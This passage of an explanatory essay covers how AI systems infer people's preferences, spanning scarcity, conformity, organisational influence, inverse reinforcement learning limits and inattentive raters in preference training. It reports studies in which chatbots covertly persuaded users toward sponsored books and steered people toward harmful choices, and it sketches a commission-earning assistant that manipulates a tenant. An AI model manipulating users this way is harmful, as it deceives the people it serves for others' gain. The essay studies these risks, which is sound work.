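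Location may account for some of the variation. In *Scarcity, cognition, and health decision-making*, Zhu, You and colleagues (2026) asked 479 adults in two rural regions of China to imagine an urgent expense of either 1,000 or 20,000 yuan. In Yunnan, the larger sum lowered the average score on reasoning puzzles from 61.5% to 54.6%. In the Shaanxi sample, where average income was less than half as high, it made no meaningful difference. The larger sum had no clear effect on patience or financial risk-taking in either region. In Yunnan, however, it raised the share who chose the safest of several vaccines from 64.6% to 82.1%, a change that an AI system measuring only financial choices would miss.

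The farm study is still the best evidence that a shortage of money impairs thinking, and *From financial scarcity to risk and time preferences* cites similar findings for Brazilian farmers after a loss of income. This is too little evidence to justify an AI system that expects poor people to choose carelessly and overrules them. Being short of money also removes options, such as flats with large deposits, and makes each remaining euro matter more. A tenant who loses their job may sensibly lower their trade-off rate from 10 euros a minute to 5, and the system should follow the new rate.

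### Going along with others

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a fourth, after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. Participants repeated the wrong answer about a third of the time, though people who judged the lines alone rarely made mistakes. Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader repeated the experiment with 210 participants in *The power of social influence* (2023) and found an error rate of 33%. Paying for correct answers reduced it to 25%. In a version with political statements, 38% of responses followed the group.

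Other people's choices can be useful information. A tenant who sees several colleagues move to the same street may reasonably expect it to be pleasant. But the tenant may also follow them to avoid standing out, a motive that belongs in the formula as a reward for conforming. Asch found that people made far fewer errors when they could write their answers privately, so many of those who went along with the group must have known the group was wrong.

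The economist Timur Kuran called this kind of concealment "preference falsification", which means misrepresenting what one wants because of perceived social pressure. He used the idea to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many who took part.

Kuran's argument implies that a small change in one person can change what a whole group says publicly. Suppose ten employees would all like to work from home, but each will say so only after a certain number of colleagues have. That number is zero for one person, two for two people, and three, four, five and so on up to nine for the other seven. The first person speaks up and nobody follows. But if one of the two people waiting for two colleagues needed only one, that person would speak, then the other, and so on until all ten had spoken. A survey would show support rising from 10% to 100%, although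 nobody's preference had changed.

Historical cases are weak tests of this theory because nobody recorded what people privately wanted. Leonardo Bursztyn, Georgy Egorov and Stefano Fiorin compared private and public answers directly in *From Extreme to Mainstream* (2020). Shortly before the 2016 US election, they asked people in strongly Republican states whether to authorise a small donation to an anti-immigration group. About 54% agreed when the answer was private, and 34% when others might learn of it. The gap disappeared among people who had first heard that Donald Trump was certain to win their state. The experiment covers one charged subject, so the gap may differ in size for choices about flats or working hours.

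If the employer provides the assistant and can read its records, the tenant is using it in a public setting, even when typing alone at night. What the tenant tells it about wanting to live near the office is therefore weak evidence of what they want. Their answer to the same question on a private account, or their actual bookings, would be more informative.

### Choosing on behalf of an employer

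People at work often openly make choices based on someone else's values. In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), Simon treated a decision as a conclusion that a person draws from premises. Some premises are factual, such as how long a supplier takes to deliver, and others are values, such as how much speed matters compared with price. An organisation supplies many of both by giving orders and information, training its members, teaching them a standard of efficiency, and encouraging their loyalty. A loyal member may come to judge options by how well they serve the organisation or one of its departments.

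Simon also described a zone of acceptance, within which employees follow instructions without judging each one on its merits. Obedience within this zone is weak evidence of what an employee thinks of an instruction. It shows that they value staying in the job more than refusing.

Suppose the tenant books a work trip under a rule that staff should take the cheapest train, and saves the company 30 euros by travelling four hours longer. A system that treated this as a personal choice would conclude that the tenant values an hour at no more than 7.50 euros. The tenant's own rate, in the flats example, is 15 euros an hour. The company's rule produced the lower figure, so the system should use it for the next work trip but not for the tenant's holidays. A calendar that mixes work and private bookings therefore needs to record whether the person made each choice as an employee or for themselves.

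Simon did not regard this influence as a defect, because a well-designed organisation gives people premises they could not have worked out alone. An employee who has never studied fire safety can still store chemicals correctly by following the rules. But Simon judged such decisions by the organisation's goals, which may differ from those the employee would choose.

### An assistant with something to sell

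An AI assistant also supplies premises, because it decides which options to show and how to describe them. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how far an assistant can steer people this way. The researchers asked 2,012 American eBook readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, and the readers expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books on offer as sponsored. Some readers used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five leading language models.

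| Way of promoting sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search page lists them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot lists them first, describes all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

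If people had chosen at random, 20% of choices would have been sponsored. Conversation alone made little difference, but the share of sponsored choices more than doubled when the models were instructed to persuade, with no significant differences between the five models. The accuracy score counts people who noticed no bias as zero. Only 22.3% of the group that faced open persuasion without labels noticed any bias.

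The models praised the sponsored books and wrote about 67 more words on each than on the others. But the best predictors of success were warnings about the other books and flat, brief descriptions of them. The models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so this correlation doesn't prove which tactics worked.

The labels, tested in a second experiment some weeks after the first, lowered the share of sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The researchers had planned the samples to detect differences of about 10 points, so labelling may still have a modest benefit, but it clearly didn't neutralise the persuasion.

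In the choice formula, persuasion changes the person's *estimate* of an option's utility. It can have the same effect on choices as a reward, even though nobody receives anything. Compared with neutral descriptions, persuasion multiplied the odds of a sponsored choice by about 4.3. If an assistant could do the same for flat A, it would affect the choice of a tenant with a β of 0.02 as much as a reward of 73 euros a month. An observer who ignored the persuasion would infer a trade-off rate of about 12.90 euros a minute. People may well be harder to persuade about a year's rent than about a free book.

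Salvi and colleagues also offered each person a dollar in place of the chosen book. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups, and the researchers take this as a sign of real conviction. It is weaker evidence that the steering was harmless, because people who had just heard a book praised may overvalue it relative to a dollar, and most people in every group took the dollar.

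In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sahand Sabour and colleagues had 233 people discuss financial or emotional decisions with an AI system. Among those making financial decisions, 62.3% moved towards harmful options when the system had a hidden aim of steering them, compared with 35.8% when it was neutral. For emotional decisions, the figures were 42.3% and 12.8%. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested the political persuasiveness of 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. The training and instructions that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

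Figures from real shops are harder to interpret. The law professors Bartholomew and Becher report that, according to Mastercard, its shopping assistant turns 15% to 20% more visits into purchases than ordinary search does. Shoppers could be finding what they want more easily, or the assistant could be persuading them to buy. Pressure can also backfire. In a study the professors describe, people booking travel went against their own stated preferences after learning that their choices were predictable. An assistant that tells people what it expects them to want may therefore change what they choose, making their choices worse evidence of their preferences.

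### Which pressures to keep

An assistant choosing a flat today has to count everything that will affect the tenant after the move, including the employer's approval. When it stores what it has learned, it should keep the 100 euros for the employer's approval separate from the tenant's 10 euros a minute, because the tenant may change jobs. Suppose another flat saves 25 minutes compared with B and costs 300 euros a month more. While the tenant has the job, the flat's advantages are worth 350 euros, 250 for the time saved and 100 for the approval, so it is the better choice. Once the tenant leaves the job, they are worth only 250. A system that had stored a single rate of 14 euros a minute would still value them at 350 and would rent the flat, leaving the tenant 50 euros a month worse off.

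A budget needs similar treatment. If the tenant can pay at most 1,100 euros, the assistant must obey that limit but not treat it as a trade-off rate. After a pay rise, flat A may be the right choice even though the tenant's trade-off rate hasn't changed.

A promise is a pressure that people take on deliberately. If the tenant has promised to live within walking distance of an elderly father, an assistant should honour the promise as part of what the tenant cares about, rather than dismiss it as outside interference. It should store the promise separately from the tenant's general taste in neighbourhoods, since the father may move or release the tenant from it.

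The assistant should give an invented deadline no weight, and it can help by asking the letting agent for proof or more time. If another applicant really is about to sign, the assistant has to act before noon, but it should infer little about the tenant's trade-off rate from such a rushed choice. Threats are harder to handle because someone who gives in to one may have good reason to, and refusing their instruction could put them in danger. Even so, their compliance is not evidence that they want the result.

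In less obvious cases, an assistant could ask whether the person would stand by the choice after learning what had influenced it. Salvi and colleagues did something similar when they told participants which books were sponsored and offered them the dollar again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion and by a non-significant 1.2 points in the search group. Most people who had kept a book still kept it. This check can't fully undo the influence, because people have already heard the sales talk by then, and persuasion may also have a lasting effect on what they want.

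The assistant should be most careful with choices it has influenced. If it earns a commission on flats near the office and talks the tenant into one, it may record the higher rate of 12.90 euros as the tenant's own. It would then recommend even more expensive flats near the office, and could defend each recommendation by pointing to the tenant's earlier choices.

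## Inferring goals from the behaviour of people who make mistakes

Even if nobody has put pressure on the tenant, an AI system has to infer what the tenant wants from what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of this problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and the system learns behaviour that scores well on it. In the inverse problem, the system observes someone's behaviour and tries to infer the reward function behind it.

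The system could copy the person's behaviour instead of inferring the goals behind it. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) says that copying works well when data are plentiful and new situations resemble the old ones. Otherwise, a reward function is more useful. For example, an assistant that knows how a tenant trades money against time can choose a flat in a city where the tenant has never lived. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who published one of the first papers on inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, also hoped the method would help explain how people and animals learn.

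### From actions to probabilities

The system starts with a set of possible reward functions and a prior probability for each. Its human model gives the likelihood for each one, which is the probability that someone with that reward function would act as this person did. The system multiplies each prior probability by the corresponding likelihood and rescales the results to add up to 1. This gives the posterior, the probability of each reward function given the behaviour.

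Suppose the system considers three trade-off rates for the tenant and initially treats them as equally likely. It models the tenant's choices using the Boltzmann rule with a β of 0.02 and no default tendency. The tenant chooses flat A over flat B. On another occasion, the tenant chooses B over a flat that also saves 25 minutes but costs 300 euros a month more than B.

| Euros per minute | Prior | Chance of taking A over B | Chance of taking B over the dearer flat | Posterior |
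| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 33% | 27% | 95% | 24% |
| 10 | 33% | 73% | 73% | 51% |
| 14 | 33% | 95% | 27% | 24% |

The likelihood of both choices together is about 0.53 at a rate of 10 euros and 0.26 at each of the other rates, so 10 euros is now the most probable rate. Observing more choices would make the estimate more precise.

Most research on the method concerns sequences of steps, such as a route through a city. The human model must then also describe how people plan, because the value of a step depends on what it makes possible later. Researchers usually assume that people add up all the reward that will follow a step, counting later reward a little less, and mostly take the step with the highest total.

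Many reward functions can fit the same behaviour even when this assumption is correct. Some of the ambiguity is harmless, like the difference between counting in euros and in cents. Watching the person in more situations can remove much of the rest, as varying the rents did for the tenant. But if the system doesn't know what kinds of mistakes the person makes, the resulting ambiguity is not harmless, and watching the person in more situations doesn't remove it.

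### A tenant who wants high rents

Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), proved that a system can't learn both the human model and the reward function from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a reward function paired with a planner that turns it into behaviour. The system observes only the behaviour, and very different pairs can produce the same behaviour.

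| How the tenant chooses | What the tenant wants |
| --- | --- |
| Sensibly, with some mistakes | Low rent and a short commute |
| Perversely, treating everything they want as something to avoid | High rent and a long commute |
| In this way whatever they want | Nothing |
| By taking whatever scores highest at that moment | To do exactly what they do |

The second tenant's reward function is the first tenant's with a minus sign in front, and the second tenant's planner reverses the sign again, so the two always act alike. The third tenant's planner ignores the reward function, so it can be combined with any reward function, and the behaviour doesn't rule any of them out.

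More observation can't help, because the four tenants would also behave identically in every new situation. If the landlord raises the rent of flat A, the sensible tenant and the perverse one both become less likely to take it. Mindermann and Armstrong's proof assumes that the system already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so there is nothing left to observe. Applying an earlier theorem, they add that whatever the system then does for the person, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

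When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the complexity of a pair, made up of a planner and a reward function, by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running the planner on the reward function reproduces the behaviour, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The third tenant's pair is close to this minimum because it consists of the behaviour plus a short instruction to ignore all wants. The perverse tenant's pair needs only two more minus signs than the sensible tenant's.

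The sensible explanation is probably longer than the third one, because it also has to specify which actions are mistakes and how bad they are. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include the size of each such effect. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that the sensible explanation is longer, but they don't prove it. Their result also depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the right answer is the shortest program.

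### What to add to the evidence

People do work out what others want, and nobody thinks the tenant likes high rents. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that people can't have derived these from observation alone. An AI system would need some of these assumptions as well.

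If we assume that people get more of what they want than they would by chance, we can rule out the perverse tenant and the one who wants nothing. This assumption still allows for the tenant who wants to do exactly what they do, since that tenant always succeeds. To exclude this one, we could assume that what the tenant wants from a flat depends only on a few things, such as rent and travel time. Sometimes no reward function of this kind fits the tenant's choices unless the tenant made a mistake, as when they reject a flat with lower rent and a shorter journey.

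A system could also use people's judgements about who is being irrational. People often agree on this, but not always. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite a 1974 study of Allais's lottery problem, in which people disagreed about the rational answer and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A system that relied on such judgements would have to decide whose to use and when to ask for them.

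The third approach is to describe particular human limits in detail and let the system infer how strongly each one affects the person. A researcher still has to make normative assumptions about what counts as a limit and what counts as a preference, but this approach makes those assumptions explicit enough to test.

### Temptation on the way to lunch

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, modelled how false beliefs and temptation affect people's choices. In one example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Random error is a poor explanation, because if she had simply wanted doughnuts, she could have gone to the shop's other branch, which was closer.

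In the model, a reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + kt) of its full value. Suppose k is 1, and the café is worth 10 to Alice and the doughnut shop 6. When she sets out, the shop on her route is three steps away and the café is five. The shop then counts for 1.50 and the café for 1.67, so she heads for the café. Two steps later, the shop counts for 3.00 and the café for 2.50, so she now prefers the shop, a change she didn't foresee. Beth, who has similar tastes, does foresee it and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

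The researchers' program considered many combinations of tastes, beliefs, foresight, impatience and randomness, and calculated how likely a person with each combination would be to take the observed route. From Alice's route, it inferred that she either chooses very randomly or fails to foresee temptation. If she fails to foresee temptation, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, since she set out for it, but not by enough to resist them. If the noodle shop is closed, another possible explanation for Beth's route is that she was heading there without knowing it was closed.

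In another example, a person went to the doughnut shop on two trips and the café on one. A program that ignored temptation inferred that the person preferred doughnuts. When the model included temptation, the probability that the person preferred the café was 59%. Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54% of them thought the person preferred the café.

They also asked people to explain single trips. Among 120 people who knew that the person had chosen the café before, the most popular explanations were giving in to temptation for Alice's route and avoiding it for Beth's. Another 71 people, who knew of no earlier choices, wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation, and the program also rated those two explanations as more likely.

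Agreement from 54% of 50 people is weak support, and its similarity to 59% means little, because the 54% is a share of people and the 59% is a probability. Onlookers can also be wrong about what someone wants, and Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgement. Their examples still show that counting choices can give the wrong answer, so a lunch-ordering assistant that relied on counting might order doughnuts every day for someone who is trying to avoid them.

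### How wrong can the human model be?

Any list of human limits will be incomplete, so it matters whether a small error in the human model leads to a small error about what the person wants. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied this with a computer game in which a player lands a spacecraft on a pad and a system infers the pad's position from how the player flies. Ten human players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a system that expected expert flying could mistake the crash site for the target. As the researchers gradually changed the assumed model from expert flying to an imitation of these players, the system's error about the pad's position shrank.

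Hong and colleagues also proved that when actions can vary continuously, a human model can be almost exactly right in every situation and still lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. Their proof uses a hypothetical person who departs from the model at precisely the recorded actions, which is unlikely to happen by accident. Under a condition that rules out such cases, the average squared error is at most proportional to the gap between assumed and actual behaviour. The condition requires, roughly, that once an action has become less likely as some reward grows, further growth in that reward does not make it more likely again. They found a simple navigation problem that violates this natural-sounding condition.

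In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors the standard models of human choice can tolerate. A model that assumes people choose perfectly can't tolerate any. The Boltzmann rule is safer. If the person takes the best action most often, the system will still learn which actions are best, even when the frequencies of the other actions don't fit the rule. The system will also still rank plans correctly if it has the wrong value of β.

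This last point is consistent with the earlier example, in which a deadline halved β and an observer inferred 9 euros a minute instead of 10, because that observer saw only one pair of flats and had fixed the value of a euro in advance. With choices among many different flats, a system that uses the same wrong β throughout will misjudge the weights on money and time by the same factor, so their ratio, which is the trade-off rate, stays at 10.

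Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that even a tiny error about how much a person discounts the future, or about what their actions lead to, can cause a system to infer a reward function that has almost nothing to do with the true one.

For example, suppose a person discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.99 per month. Add to their reward function a payment of 990,000 euros for moving into flat A and a charge of 1,000,000 euros a month later. The two cancel, because 0.99 × 1,000,000 is 990,000, so the person behaves as before and nobody can tell from their behaviour whether the payments belong in the reward function. But a system that uses a discount factor of 0.989 would value the charge at only 989,000 euros and count moving into A as a gain of 1,000 euros, which is enough to change the choice of flat.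 Larger payments would produce a larger error, without limit.

Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming that a single reward function fits the data best, and for measuring error by the distance between the numbers in two reward functions. By that measure, doubling every number in a reward function moves it a long way without changing any choice, and a function with tiny numbers is close to its exact opposite. Skalse and Abate's own measure compares how two reward functions rank plans, but it first rescales the functions to the same size, so reversing a faint preference counts as much as reversing a strong one.

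The two sets of results can be reconciled. Skalse and Abate ask for a guarantee that covers every possible reward function, including ones with million-euro payments that cancel out, whereas only one number was unknown in the spacecraft game. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true one remains among them. For the tenant, a system could allow only reward functions based on rent and travel time, which would exclude the payments. But it would go wrong if the tenant also cared about something else, such as living near an elderly father.

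### When mistakes are informative

An AI system can sometimes learn more about a person's goals when the person makes mistakes than when they are perfectly rational. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control, in small artificial environments. When the system knew the kind and degree of irrationality, all but one kind, a distorted perception of gains and losses, could reveal more about the reward function than perfect rationality did.

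In the flat example, perfectly rational tenants with rates of 10 and 14 euros a minute would both always choose flat A over flat B, so an observer who saw only these choices could never tell the tenants apart. With a β of 0.02, the first tenant chooses A 73% of the time and the second 95%, so an observer who knows β can eventually distinguish them by watching repeated choices.

Chan and colleagues simulated a driver with four possible reward functions and varied how many steps ahead it planned. The most far-sighted driver merged between two other cars under all four. The more short-sighted drivers did the same unless they cared a lot about speed, in which case they went off the road to overtake. The table shows the reported scores converted into the probability that the system typically gave to the true reward function.

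| Steps the driver planned ahead | Probability given to the true reward function |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 7 | 25%, no better than guessing |

These benefits disappeared when the system wrongly treated an irrational person as a Boltzmann chooser. In some cases it would have done better to keep its prior. Suppose a short-sighted person takes a small reward nearby because they haven't noticed a much larger one further away. A system that expects people to see both rewards will infer that this person values the two about equally.

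The model of the human didn't have to be exact. In many cases, a system that assumed the right kind of irrationality but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed the Boltzmann rule. So did a system that assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness. The research used only simulated people, because experimenters can't look up a real person's true reward function, so it remains unclear how often real mistakes are this helpful.

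### Learning how a person decides

A system can try to learn from data how a person makes decisions, instead of assuming a particular kind of irrationality in advance. The impossibility result still applies, so every such method builds in some assumptions about how people think. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from their behaviour in several similar tasks, and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

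*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) assumes that people run a known search procedure but may stop it early. The system infers both what each person or group wants and how long they search. For example, someone may prefer a distant exit from a maze when the way there is obvious, but settle for another exit when the way is hard to find. The Boltzmann rule can't explain this change, because the value of reaching the distant exit is the same in both cases. Trying many search lengths takes little extra computation, since each stage of the search continues from the one before.

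The researchers tested the method on simulated maze runners, on people describing colours to a partner, and on human chess games. In chess, the inferred amount of search rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed. The chess games test only whether the method can infer effort, because the researchers assumed that every player wanted to win.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that allows for people planning further ahead at some moments than at others. The method learns one reward function and several ways of pursuing it, each looking a different number of steps ahead. It then learns which mixture of these best predicts what people do in each situation. The data came from 52 people who crossed a simulated street and 47 who overtook cars on a simulated highway.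 Inferred planning depth correlated with how anxious or impulsive people said they were.

In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) studied one-off choices between two patients who need the same kidney. Their model first transforms each fact about a patient, for instance by reducing the number of dependents to "none" or "some", then adds up the results and compares the patients. It learns the transformations separately for each decision-maker. The next table compares how accurately the learned models and more standard methods predicted choices held out of training.

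| Task | Source | Standard method | Learned process |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mazes, simulated runners | Jacob and colleagues | 20% | 44% |
| Colour game, players grouped by skill | Jacob and colleagues | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| Colour game, rounds grouped by difficulty | Jacob and colleagues | 83.5% | 82.7% |
| Chess, grouped by player's rating | Jacob and colleagues | 43.8% | 44.2% |
| Crossing a street | Kim and colleagues | 54.9% | 64.7% |
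| Overtaking on a highway | Kim and colleagues | 62.9% | 71.8% |
| Kidneys, 15 people | Cousins and colleagues | 90% | 90% |
| Kidneys, 40 people | Cousins and colleagues | 89% | 90% |

The largest gain, in the mazes, is the least impressive because Jacob and colleagues generated the runners' behaviour from their own model. Among the results with real people, only the two from Kim and colleagues show a substantial improvement. In those two, the system became better at predicting what people would do, but the new reward function was consistent with the one the standard method had learned, so the estimate of what people wanted was not very different.

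Models that are about equally accurate can also disagree about a person's trade-offs. For one participant in the kidney study, the two-stage model predicted 78% of choices correctly, and a standard model with a fixed weight for each fact predicted 76%. According to the two-stage model, this person treated one dependent as nearly equivalent to several, and considered how much longer a patient would live only if the patient had no dependents. Other rules might fit the same choices, so the person may not have thought this way. If they did, extra years of life make no difference to them when both patients have dependents, but an AI system with fixed weights would always count those years.

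## Learning from people's comparisons of two answers

A language model can answer a question about a lease in many ways, and people rarely choose between such answers in daily life. Developers therefore pay raters to compare answers, then use the comparisons to infer what people want. The raters are short of time and attention too, so their comparisons can be as misleading as the tenant's choices.

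### From labels to a trained model

The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the usual procedure, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. A rater reads a question and two answers and marks the one they prefer. A reward model, usually a neural network, learns to score answers in a way that fits many of these choices. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

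The scores normally follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log odds of choosing one answer over another (the logarithm of one probability divided by the other) equal the difference between their scores. Raters should choose an answer 73% of the time if it scores 1 point more than its rival, and 88% of the time if it scores 2 points more. The model is the Boltzmann rule for two options, with no default tendency and a β of 1 for every rater and every pair. Fitting it means finding the scores that make the recorded labels most probable.

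The last step penalises moving away from the original language model. This works like the penalty for departing from a default, so the earlier formula for choice probabilities also describes the ideal trained model, with the original model as the default and the scores as utilities. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, trains the language model on the labels without a separate reward model. Huang, Zong and colleagues point out in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) that existing methods treat a pair on which raters split three to two the same as a pair on which all five agreed.

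### What the raters read

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) studied how closely raters read. In the study, 300 people compared 1,000 pairs of answers on a screen that blurred the text except where the mouse pointed, and three people judged each pair. On average they skipped 22 words of the answer they rejected and 16 words of the one they chose, mostly towards the end. Some of the skipped words were probably ones like "the", which readers barely look at.

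Two raters who compared the same pair of answers agreed 59% of the time, and those who disagreed had read about as much of the text as those who agreed. Skipping text may still do harm, because two raters who both miss a mistake in the last paragraph can agree and both be wrong.

Raters also sometimes change their minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer both times in only 68% of 75 cases.

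### Close pairs and hidden differences

Xing's model of such labels, which builds on rational inattention, drops the assumption that raters see the difference equally well in every pair. The log odds of choosing one answer over another are

η + βΔ.

Δ, the deliberative difference, is how much better the answer is by the rater's deliberative preference. Choice sharpness, β, now varies from pair to pair with how easily the rater can see the difference. η is the default tendency, such as favoring the longer answer or the one on the left.

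Suppose a tenant asks a language model to summarize a lease, and it writes two summaries. If both are accurate and one is slightly better worded, Δ might be 0.2, and β might be 1 because the difference is easy to see. If one summary instead gives the notice period as one month when the lease says three, Δ might be 4, but β might be only 0.05 because raters would have to read the lease to notice the error. With no default, the log odds are 0.2 in both cases, and raters choose the better summary 55% of the time. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model therefore gives the same small difference in score for both pairs, even though a tenant who relied on the wrong notice period could lose two months' rent.

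Collecting more labels solves only part of the problem. Xing proved a lower bound on the number of labels needed to tell whether an answer is better by a given amount or worse by the same amount. If βΔ is 0.2 and the chance of error must be at most 5%, the bound is 82 labels. If raters saw the difference twice as clearly, the bound would be 21. But even a million labels would show only that βΔ is 0.2, which is equally true of the clumsy summary and the wrong one. And if raters had a default of 0.3 towards the wrong summary, perhaps because it was shorter, the log odds of choosing the better summary would fall to −0.1, and most raters would choose the wrong one.

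### Three correct majorities and a wrong ranking

Uneven attention can produce a wrong ranking of answers even if most raters choose correctly on every pair. In Xing's example, answers A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0, and there is no default. The log odds of raters choosing the better answer are ε for A over B, ε for A over C and 5ε for B over C, where ε is small and positive. A's lead over C is larger than B's, but raters find it much harder to see.

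No set of scores can reproduce these log odds. If A leads B by ε and B leads C by 5ε, then A should lead C by 6ε, but the log odds for that pair are only ε. The Bradley–Terry model has to compromise. Set C's score to 0 and call the other two scores a and b. When ε is small and raters compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit minimises

(a − b − ε)² + (a − ε)² + (b − 5ε)².

Setting the derivatives with respect to a and b to zero gives 2a − b = 2ε and 2b − a = 4ε. The solution is a = 8/3 ε and b = 10/3 ε, so B outranks A.

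The order is still wrong at an ε of 0.4, for which the next table gives the exact fit.

| Pair | True difference | β | Raters who choose the better answer | Share the fitted scores predict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B and C | 1 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |

B scores high because raters can easily tell that it is better than C. These figures assume unlimited labels, so hiring more raters wouldn't help, but changing the mix of comparisons would. For small ε, A would score above B if raters compared A with B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, or if they never compared A with C. The ranking therefore depends partly on which pairs the developers happened to show. If raters saw the differences in all pairs equally clearly, the problem would disappear, because a common β multiplies every score by the same factor.

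### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Xing checked whether the log odds add up in votes from Chatbot Arena, a platform where people compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. After dropping ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 remaining votes, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models.

The test splits the log odds into a part that some set of scores could produce and a cyclic part that no scores could. The cyclic part accounts for 31% of the sum of squares in the three-answer example and 4.2% in the Arena votes. Chance variation produces a cyclic part even when the true log odds come from one score per model, so Xing simulated that case 2,000 times. The cyclic part averaged 2.5% in the simulations, and the probability of its being at least 4.2% was 0.008.

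This result depends on how the analysis treats ties, which made up 31% of the original votes. When Xing counted each tie as half a win for each model, the probability rose to 0.06. Also including pairs with few votes weakened the evidence further.

The votes also combine many questions and many people, which can create cycles even when every voter pays attention. Suppose one voter ranks three models X, Y, Z from best to worst, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. Each voter is consistent, but two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. The philosopher Condorcet described this paradox in the 18th century. Xing therefore treats the Arena result as consistent with uneven attention but not as proof of it.

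The misfit was also small. Using a single score per model lost about 0.0034 bits of information per vote, part of which was noise, so one score is a good summary of how these models compare overall. That score could still be badly wrong about particular answers with hidden flaws. The test would also miss a default that adds up across pairs. For example, if raters give every answer the same bonus for each extra paragraph, the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly and the bonus becomes part of the score.

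### Timing the raters

One proposed remedy is to record how long raters take, because in the drift-diffusion model quick choices suggest large differences between the options. Xing examined an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. A choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

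Xing suggests that response times could help separate close pairs from hidden differences, but this may be too hopeful because the bars were fully visible. A rater who never spots the wrong notice period gathers no evidence about it, so they should take about as long as someone comparing two equally good summaries. Response times are more likely to reflect how large a difference the rater *perceived*.

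Results with real preferences are mixed. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) tests a model on food choices by people whose data was left out of training. The model was right 63.1% of the time when given 16 of these people's earlier choices, and 70.5% of the time when also given the response times.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, had less success with MultiPref, a collection of comparisons of language-model answers by 227 raters. Their method sorts each rater's comparisons from fastest to slowest, so that differences in reading speed between raters don't matter, and trains the reward model to score the two answers further apart when the rater chose faster. In simulations it matched the standard model's performance with 61% to 83% of the data, but the real response times from MultiPref were not useful. The raters had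 also graded and justified each choice, which may have obscured how long the choice itself took.

Sorting the comparisons by how much four raters agreed raised the reward model's score on a standard test by 3.0 percentage points. Using the raters' own statements of whether a preference was clear or slight raised it by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

### Lowering β where a bias is likely

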